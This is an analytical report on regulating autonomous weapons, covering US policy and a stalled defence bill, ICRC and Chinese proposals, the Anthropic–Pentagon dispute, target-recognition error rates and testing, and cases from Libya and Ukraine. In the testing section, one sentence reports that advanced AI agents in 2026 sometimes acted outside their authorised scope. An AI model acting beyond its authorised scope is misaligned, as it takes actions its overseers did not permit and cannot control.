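The presidential memorandum requires the updated directive to be consistent with adopting AI faster and with keeping AI controllable and commanders accountable. The update was due in September, and it is unclear whether the department issued it. The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the associated guidance.

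That sentence illustrates the main objection to relying on national policy, which is that a government can withdraw its own policy. Other countries and the civilians the policy was meant to protect have no say. Congress has made it harder to withdraw the directive quietly by requiring the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain it, and by requiring the department to report any waivers. These requirements make changes visible but don't prevent them. However, the directive has lasted since 2012 under presidents of both parties, and national policy is easier to keep up to date than a treaty because officials can revise it quickly.

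### The defence bill for 2027

A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, although it would still bind only the United States. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote the judgement requirement and the review process into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would go further and ban AI from nuclear targeting.

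The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but some of its rules could still restrict the weapons. If operators must always be able to intervene, the Pentagon may struggle to approve a munition that keeps operating after jamming cuts its link to them. That ability is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy. Enforcement may also be weak, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds.

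The bill has since stalled. On 14 July the Senate fell short of the votes needed to begin debate on the committee's draft, and on 22 July the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. By mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has urged Congress to include strong safeguards on military AI in the final bill.

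The draft would also authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which the House version lacks. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth ordered the Pentagon on 30 September to prepare a similar command by October 2027. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for including the command in the bill as shaky.

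If Congress enacts nothing before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The human-judgement rules could well return. The committee took most of them from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee after Democrats won control of the Senate in November.

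## The case for limits short of a full ban

Some governments and experts would permit certain autonomous weapons and forbid others. They think existing law leaves too much undecided, but they would still let ships use autonomous defences against missiles. Some would base the limits on the type of weapon, while others would wait to permit weapons until the technology is reliable.

### Two prohibitions and a set of limits

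The two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the use of all others. In its best-known version, which the ICRC (2021) recommended on 12 May 2021, a new treaty would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and would limit the rest. Stop Killer Robots now asks for much the same structure, as Anews reported. The ICRC and the campaign differ more in their reasoning. The ICRC shares the ethical worry about machines deciding who dies, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, argues mainly that users of these weapons would be likely to break the law.

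The first prohibition covers weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained" (ICRC, 2026). A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot judge whether releasing it is lawful. A munition whose software keeps learning in the field might ignore buses during testing and attack them a month later. Predictability is a matter of degree, though, and an analyst told Defense One (2021) to expect arguments over what "unpredictable" means. Artillery shells also miss, but gunners know roughly how often and by how far. The prohibition makes most sense if it applies only to weapons whose errors nobody can estimate.

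The second prohibition is needed because a person's legal status can change in a moment. A rifleman is a lawful target until he is wounded or raises his hands, and then he is protected. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of legal violations. It cites the ban on denying quarter, which forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to get such weapons once armies have them.

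The clause the ICRC proposed in August covers any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. Like the campaign's proposal, it would outlaw sentry guns that automatically fire at people but not munitions that attack tanks. It would also cover a munition built to attack vehicles if its users reprogrammed it to look for people.

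The remaining weapons would face several limits, including one on the type of target. The ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and a sensor can easily miss a change in these. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. Its shape stays the same, so a weapon that recognises buses cannot detect when the bus has stopped being a target. This restriction was still in the expert group's draft in December 2025 but had disappeared by July 2026, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

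Limits on where and how long a weapon can search keep the user's knowledge of the area relevant. Suppose a civilian lorry resembling a rocket launcher crosses a valley once every three hours on average. A weapon that searches the valley for 20 minutes has roughly a one-in-ten chance of encountering such a lorry, but if it searches for a whole day, it will encounter about eight. A wider search area has a similar effect, and the user will also know less about what is in it.

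Scale matters because errors add up. If one attack in fifty hits a civilian vehicle, a commander who releases one munition will probably hit none, while one who releases 200 should expect to hit four. The second commander also cannot weigh the expected civilian harm of each of 200 strikes in a single order. The ICRC's 2021 position therefore links the limits on duration, area and scale to a person's ability to judge and control a specific attack.

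The 2021 position also suggests using the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and requiring effective supervision, with a way to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The supervision requirement is the most demanding for armies because it conflicts with munitions that keep working under jamming, as does the similar rule in the Senate's draft defence bill.

States have regulated mines in a similar way. The ICRC has pointed out that the CCW placed limits on landmines in general in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, and that a majority of states then banned anti-personnel mines. Mines that only a vehicle's weight sets off remained legal. The ICRC repeated its call for the two prohibitions on 21 November 2026, just after the CCW's conference ended, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

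### China's five features

China also divides autonomous weapons into two classes, but it would prohibit far fewer of them. In a working paper for the CCW's expert group in July 2022, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control. It gave unacceptable weapons five basic characteristics:

1. They carry enough explosive, or have other means, to kill.
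2. No human intervenes in or controls them at any point while they carry out a task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expected.

On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, and hardly anything in service comes close. The Phalanx falls outside the definition because its operator can switch it off, as does a sentry gun that shoots people at a border if a guard can turn it off. Harpy attacks only radars whose signals match its library, and it learns nothing in flight, so it would fall outside the definition even if its crew couldn't recall it. The nearest match is probably an ordinary anti-personnel mine, which usually has the first four features but isn't unacceptable either, because it does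 not learn.

Armies would give up almost nothing under a ban on weapons with all five features in China's definition, and a state could support the ban while keeping every autonomous weapon it owns. The fourth feature is already illegal, since IHL forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that they cannot stop and that develops in ways they did not expect. A ban can still be useful before anyone fields the weapon. States prohibited blinding lasers in 1995 before anyone had fielded them, and the ICRC cites this as a precedent for its own proposal. However, armies were already developing blinding lasers, so the states that joined gave up something they could soon have had.

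### Waiting for reliable technology

Another group accepts autonomous weapons in principle but thinks the available AI is not good enough to run them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took this position in February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and said that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he wrote that current frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails did not exist.

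Unlike the dignity argument, this objection could be temporary. If a model passed demanding tests under proper oversight, Amodei would have little reason to withhold it. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, and says it did not accept. He did not say how reliable they would have to be, which leaves the supplier to decide when its own objection has been met.

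The objection also applies only to models like Claude, which can produce results that diverge from their developers' goals, and not to the radar matching in Harpy. Horowitz shares the doubt about language models, and by his account the Pentagon was not using them to pick targets, so the two sides may have largely agreed about the technology even though they fell out over who was entitled to set the limit.

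### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts, most of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions and could not directly see how the military used its model.

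In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Starting in December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Hegseth's January memo required the lawful-use clause in the department's AI contracts.

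Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the account before Lin, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain label is meant for companies whose products might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael called him a liar with a "God complex".

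On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said at the time that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The Pentagon largely controls this limit, because it can change its own policy and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

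The department then issued formal notices under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

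Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no statutory basis for the designation. She also wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the statute treated "a contractor's honest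 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it.

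### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and controls the money, and courts can review what the government does, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If one supplier may forbid a lawful use because it has doubts, another could forbid strikes on a country where it does business, and the armed forces would have to fight under many different company policies. Unlawful uses would remain illegal under the clause the Pentagon wanted.

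Another argument is practical, since officers need to know before a battle that their software will do what they order. A company can train a model to refuse some requests, and customers can't easily find those refusals by inspecting it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The problem also extends to contractors, since a weapons manufacturer may use Claude in its own work. Michael made this point on CNBC on 20 November, complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those restrictions are broader than the two Anthropic held out for,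 according to Lin's account, so he may have been describing its standard terms.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the military move to another supplier. His objection on weapons was about the product's reliability. A manufacturer that knows how its engine fails can refuse to certify it for a certain altitude without making the air force's decisions. His objection to mass surveillance rested instead mostly on democratic values and on his view that the law had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon's democratic argument is stronger on surveillance, because legislatures normally decide when a law is out of date.

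The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic did not contest. It is a much weaker reason to bar other companies from using Claude in their defence work. The Pentagon needs the practical argument to justify that restriction, and the evidence for it is mixed. The government conceded that Anthropic could not alter the model after deployment. The appeals court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither court decided whether a language model is fit to control a weapon.

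A supplier's refusal is a weak restraint on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon found another supplier the same day, and Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its policy. Only governments could make rules that apply to every supplier and army.

### Objections from campaigners and militaries

Campaigners doubt that conditions on the use of a weapon will survive a war. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that widespread deployment could weaken long-standing legal restraints and that the weapons could become entrenched in military practice. A 30-minute time limit is a software setting, and a commander who is losing ground has a strong reason to change it to six hours. The front may also move from empty fields into a town while the weapons and their settings stay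 the same.

Submarine warfare is a discouraging precedent. Under a protocol agreed in London in 1936, submarines generally could not sink a merchant ship until they had brought its passengers and crew to safety, which took away most of a submarine's advantage. The United States had accepted this rule, but its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

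Flat bans can erode too, as the recent withdrawals from the treaty against anti-personnel mines show. The campaign also relies on conditions, since it would permit autonomous weapons against vehicles within limits on time and place. Its objection therefore does not defeat the two-tier approach, but it is a good reason to prefer limits that outsiders can see being broken. The proof that an army exceeded a time limit is in its own records, but outsiders have a better chance of finding out if it buys sentry guns that fire at people by themselves and trains troops to use them. A drone that can fly with or without a pilot's approval would be hard to police under either rule.

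Militaries can object that a ban on targeting people removes weapons they need. Infantry are among the most common targets in a land war, and in Ukraine Russian troops have often attacked in small groups on foot or on motorcycles. If autonomous weapons may attack only vehicles, soldiers have a reason to leave theirs and continue on foot. An understaffed unit guarding a long front at night could not use guns that fire by themselves. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would also rule out attacks on a civilian pickup with a machine gun on the back or a house that serves as a headquarters.

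These losses are real but smaller than they first appear. An army could still attack all of these targets with human-controlled weapons. Attacks on infantry seldom require the speed of an autonomous weapon. Jamming is the harder problem, although both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable limits the drones' range, so the ban would most limit attacks on people far behind the front, where an army usually knows least about who is a civilian.

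The ban on targeting people is therefore the easiest part of the ICRC's proposal to defend, even for someone who rejects the dignity argument. The restriction to objects that are military by nature is harder to defend as a flat rule. It protects the bus, but it also protects an armed pickup in an empty desert, where a limit on where the weapons may be used would already keep civilians safe.

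## Can a machine tell who may be attacked?

The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack tanks but not people. Whether this distinction is right depends partly on what recognition software can do. Recognizing a tank mostly requires a clear image, but even a perfect image of a person might not show whether he may be attacked.

### From pixels to a target

A drone's camera turns each picture into a grid of numbers that record the brightness of every point. The recognition software runs those numbers through a long series of calculations and produces a confidence score for each category it was trained on, perhaps 0.87 for "truck" and 0.09 for "bus". During training, the software adjusts these calculations after each mistake until its scores mostly match the developers' labels. Training a drone to recognize a category such as "military truck" or "person" takes thousands of images, according to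 International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

The weapon then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, an object that scores 0.87 is a target and one that scores 0.75 is not. A munition that flies over 100 rocket launchers and 100 civilian lorries might select 95 launchers and 10 lorries with a low threshold, or 70 launchers and 1 lorry with a high one. Better training can reduce the overlap between the two groups' scores, but as long as some remains, someone has to decide how many launchers they are willing to miss to spare one lorry. An army under rocket fire will be tempted to set the threshold low.

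The score is easy to misread as a probability. A score of 0.87 means that 87 in 100 such objects are trucks only if the developers calibrated the software that way and the battlefield resembles the training images. A program with categories only for trucks, buses and tanks may give a combine harvester a high score for "tank". Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software matches camera images to examples and steers towards a match, but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

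An attack can also fail at other steps. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* adds that the target profile must fit the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor must detect what the profile requires, and the munition must hit the selected object. If the software and each of these three steps worked 95% of the time, independently, the whole sequence would work about 81% of the time.

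### Tanks and people

A tank has tracks, a turret and a long gun, civilians don't use them, and it is a military objective wherever it goes. Recognition software makes mistakes mainly because of smoke, camouflage nets and inflatable decoys, and engineers can reduce these mistakes with better sensors and more images. Even with these improvements, recognising a T-72 in Ukraine does not establish whose tank it is, because both sides use them. A weapon that correctly identifies a tank may also fail to detect that the crew is climbing out to surrender.

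Software can find people too, but whether they may be attacked depends on their legal status, and a body's shape and heat reveal little about that. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a man may be a lawful target while loading a mortar at noon but may not be one while digging potatoes two hours later. A military medic can carry a light weapon for self-defence and stay protected. A soldier lying beside a rifle may be taking aim or bleeding to death. The ICRC doubts that any generalised profile can deal with the "infinite number of constellations of human movement and behaviour" in war.

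More training data, such as images of raised hands and white flags, would help with some of this. Russian soldiers have surrendered to remotely piloted Ukrainian drones by signalling to the camera, so the picture sometimes contains enough information, at least for a person watching it. But often it doesn't; whether an armed man at a grain store is a fighter or a guard, for example, may depend on what he did ten minutes ago. People labelling such images would have to guess, and the software would learn their guesses. A soldier on the spot may not know either, but she can shout a warning or ask the neighbours who he is.

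Independent testers could settle the question about vehicles fairly easily by publishing how often a weapon selects tanks, decoys and civilian vehicles, in places and weather that the developers did not choose. Testing whether it can tell people apart would require actors to play medics, armed civilians, and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and human soldiers to judge the same scenes under similar pressure. Arkin's argument that machines could follow the law better than soldiers depends on that comparison, and no army appears to have published one.

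### Few combatants among many civilians

Even software with a low error rate can select as many wrong people as right ones. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20 are combatants whom an army may attack. A weapon searching the town selects 19 of the combatants (95 per cent) and, by mistake, about 20 of the other 980 people (2 per cent). Roughly half of its selections are wrong, although its maker could truthfully advertise that it classifies about 98 per cent of people correctly.

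If only 5 of the 1,000 people are combatants, the weapon selects about 5 combatants but still selects about 20 other people, so about four in five selections are wrongful.

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Correct selections | Wrongful selections | Share that is wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 51% |
| 5 | about 5 | about 20 | 81% |

In general, if *p* is the combatants' share of the population, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the wrongful share is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]. False alarms come from the large group of non-combatants, so the number of false alarms hardly changes when the combatants leave. The same weapon with the same software therefore has a higher wrongful share in a town where a few fighters are hiding than on a front line.

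The example assumes that the weapon looks at each person once, but a circling drone may examine the same man many times. Ten independent looks, each with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm about 18 per cent of the time. Successive images of one man are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. Designers can also require several matches in a row, though the weapon would then miss more combatants. A commander can make mistakes less likely by choosing where to use the weapon. In a trench that holds 200 soldiers and no civilians, it could wrongly select only people whom the law protects for other reasons, such as the wounded.

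The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, and a patrol that wrongly suspects 2 per cent of the townspeople will also have about 20 innocent suspects. But the patrol can question or detain them, while a munition can only strike or fly on. So a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for a search may be disastrous for an attack, and a commander who knew the figures for this town could hardly claim to be directing the weapon at combatants.

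### How much testing is enough

Developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.05 per cent to reduce the wrongful share in the town with 5 combatants to one in ten. Demonstrating a rate that low takes a great many trials.

If a weapon fails in a fraction *q* of cases, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, after *n* trials without a failure. For small *q* the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 such trials, and 0.05 per cent takes about 6,000. If one trial fails, the number needed to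 show a rate below 0.1 per cent rises to about 4,700.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand images from one flight over one valley count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, and good results in summer are weak evidence that the weapon will work in snow. The enemy will also change the conditions on purpose. If he learns that a munition recognises trucks by their cabs, he will cover the cabs. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deception among the reasons why these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

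Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which needed years and millions of miles of data and still work only in limited, carefully mapped places. An army cannot collect combat data on that scale before a war, and it cannot stage real surrenders at all. It also has more reason than a taxi company to worry about a missed fault, since every copy of the weapon would have it. Tests of recognition also leave out a different kind of failure. In 2026 AI companies reported that their most advanced agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, sometimes acted outside their authorised scope.

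Testing is still good at catching unreliable weapons. A weapon with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about six false alarms in 300 trials, enough to rule out using it in towns. A gun that fires at missiles over open sea needs much less proof, because there is hardly anything civilian there that it could mistake for a missile. The number of trials required is a serious obstacle mainly for weapons that search for targets among civilians, because they need a very low error rate, which is the hardest kind to demonstrate.

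### Reviewing a weapon that changes

States have a legal duty to answer part of this question before they use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol. The article prescribes no method and does not require states to publish the results, so outsiders seldom know whether a state carried out a review or how thorough it was.

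Reviewers can examine an artillery shell's design and some test firings and expect every shell of that model to behave alike. An autonomous weapon's performance depends much more on its surroundings, so an approval means little unless it states where and against which targets commanders may use the weapon.

Software updates make a weapon's approval out of date. For example, a munition's developers may learn that the enemy has started hanging nets over its trucks, retrain the software and send out a new version within a week. The new version finds the netted trucks, but it may also have begun to mistake covered market stalls for them, because retraining can alter the scores for every category. The 3,000 clean trials tested only the old version. A state that never repeats the review will end up using a weapon nobody reviewed, but repeating all of it for each update will leave the state always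 behind the enemy's camouflage.

A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of tests after any update that affects identification or selection, and to repeat the legal review when the target categories or intended surroundings change. Repeating the review matters because a target list is only data, so a unit can load a new category into an approved drone without altering its hardware. The July draft of the CCW expert group's report required tests in realistic and variable environments and "adequately predictable and reliable" targeting functions, as the ICRC noted with approval. The draft left each state to decide what counts as adequate.

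The ICRC argues that a weapon whose software keeps learning after launch would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This is persuasive, because no test before launch covers the software that eventually selects the target. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion about complex swarms, whose behaviour testers could describe only in probabilities. That goes somewhat too far if testers can estimate those probabilities, as gunners can for shells.

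### Libya in 2020

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people comes from a report to the UN Security Council, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*. It concerns an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The ICRC's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the main passage. The panel wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" pursued and attacked convoys and retreating soldiers, and that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target. An operator can control it, or it can steer itself by machine vision.

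The passage does not establish that an autonomous weapon killed anyone, though many news stories treated this as the first such killing. The panel described how the weapons were programmed but did not show that one of them chose a target. The word "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks. The panel also reported significant casualties among Haftar's forces but did not attribute any death to an autonomous attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) accordingly refers to "a possible use".

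The panel's methods add to the doubt. Its members relied largely on testimony and social media because fighting and the pandemic limited their work on the ground, according to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. The French site objects that it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the drones were flying autonomously without equipment to intercept their radio signals. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported that the manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could carry out autonomous strikes, but STM had an obvious reason to deny it, so its denial is weak evidence too. Nobody has published flight logs or an examination of a wreck, either of which could have settled the matter.

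### Guidance and search in Ukraine

Most of the AI in Ukrainian drones only completes an attack on a target that an operator has marked. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says many drones have this "target lock", according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use, has an onboard computer that takes control for the last 500 metres.

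The ICRC does not count locking on to a target that a person has already chosen as autonomous selection. The software only has to follow an object, which is much easier than identifying it, but the lock can still drift to a similar vehicle nearby. A drone flying at 25 metres a second also takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres, long enough for a soldier to drop his rifle and raise his hands.

Independent search is a different task, and the public evidence for it is patchy. Accounts of Ukraine's Hornet drone differ. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a general area more than 100 miles away and leave AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. El HuffPost describes the Hornet as a drone with target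 lock whose operator stays in contact by satellite. Both accounts may be right if the drone has two modes. Zhluktenko says that people still play a significant part in every deployed system, especially in choosing targets, and Ukrainian soldiers made a similar claim in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

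In the strongest case so far, a small Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that brought the case to light. Ukrainian experts believe that operators sent the drone to the petrol station, where it picked its own target, probably propane tanks.

The experts' evidence varies in strength. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. This makes live human control unlikely, but as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers, which are powerful enough to recognise objects but can also be used to navigate by comparing the ground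 with stored pictures. The best evidence is the code on the computer, which was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts say the code showed which objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

The reporters saw and photographed computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that a photographed unit was its product. But the experts who read the code work for or with one side in the war, and the article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed. The drone probably chose its own target, but this evidence does not prove it.

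The attack is weaker evidence about how well the software recognises objects. The drone hit the wall of a building next to the petrol station, so it may have recognised the propane tanks correctly and missed them. Better recognition would not have made the attack lawful. A petrol station is a civilian object unless, for instance, an army fuels its vehicles there, and recognising a propane tank does not establish whether one does. People chose the petrol station and trained the drone to recognise the tanks, so a perfect classifier would have carried out their choice more accurately.

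Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia also used AI-equipped drones with autonomous guidance against Kyiv on 2 December. She writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but does not say that the drones used that day did so. Some analysts she cites think Russia has been flying jet-powered drones in daylight partly to train and calibrate such systems.

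Claims about performance come mostly from people selling the drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose companies make the TFL-1, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but did not cite a test. Outside assessments are less optimistic. Early in 2026, Transformer described AI-guided drones as less accurate than skilled pilots. In December, Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, said that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

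Neither assessment includes an error rate. One cannot be calculated from the strike videos that both armies publish, because armies have little reason to release footage of mistakes, such as a drone diving at a tractor. Calculating an error rate would require complete logs from many flights, including the objects each drone examined and rejected, and investigators who could check what it actually hit.

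### Weighing civilian harm

Even if a weapon recognised every target correctly, its attacks would still have to be proportionate. A confidence score measures how likely it is that the weapon has identified an object correctly, not how many civilians would die in the attack or how much destroying the object would help to win the battle.

Software could help estimate the harm. It can count the people visible around a truck and calculate how far fragments will fly, but an overhead camera will not show a family in a cellar. Testers could check such estimates against what investigators later find at strike sites. If the software predicted two deaths on average and investigators found six, the army would have to correct the method or stop using it.

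Military advantage is harder for a machine to judge because it depends on the commander's plan. A fuel truck may be a valuable target on the morning of an offensive and almost worthless by evening, when the tanks it was meant to supply have been destroyed. The commander can set a limit before launch, such as no attack if anyone other than the target is within 50 metres. She then makes the judgement herself, and the weapon only has to check whether the limit is met. That can work for a short mission against targets of similar value. It fails when a weapon keeps searching for hours, because destroying the tenth truck on a blocked road may not justify the risk that destroying the first one did.

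No test could show that a machine weighs civilian harm against military advantage correctly, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check it against. Researchers could have software and experienced commanders judge the same hypothetical attacks and see how often they agreed. Close agreement would show only that the software imitates commanders well in similar cases. If the commanders disagreed widely among themselves, there would be no clear standard to imitate.

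## Does human control remain real in combat?

For now, people have to make the legal judgements that software cannot. Whether they really do so depends on what they can decide before launch, what they can see and stop during the mission, and what they find out afterwards. Every means of control slows an army down or makes it forgo some targets, so an army that is losing will be tempted to relax control.

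### Before launch

The ICRC's proposed limits on target types, search area, duration and number of attacks don't depend on a radio link or an alert supervisor, so they are the most dependable controls an army has. But their effectiveness is limited by what the commander knew at launch.

The main drawback of a tight search area is that mobile targets can leave it before the munition arrives. Suppose a commander restricts a munition to a circle with a radius of two kilometres around a rocket launcher's last known position, and the munition needs ten minutes to get there. A launcher driving away at 40 kilometres an hour leaves the circle in three minutes. To be sure the launcher is still inside after ten minutes, the commander would need a radius of almost seven kilometres. That circle has eleven times the area, and she will know much less about who is in it. Time limits have a similar weakness,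 because an enemy who learns that the munitions search for half an hour can hide under a bridge for 40 minutes.

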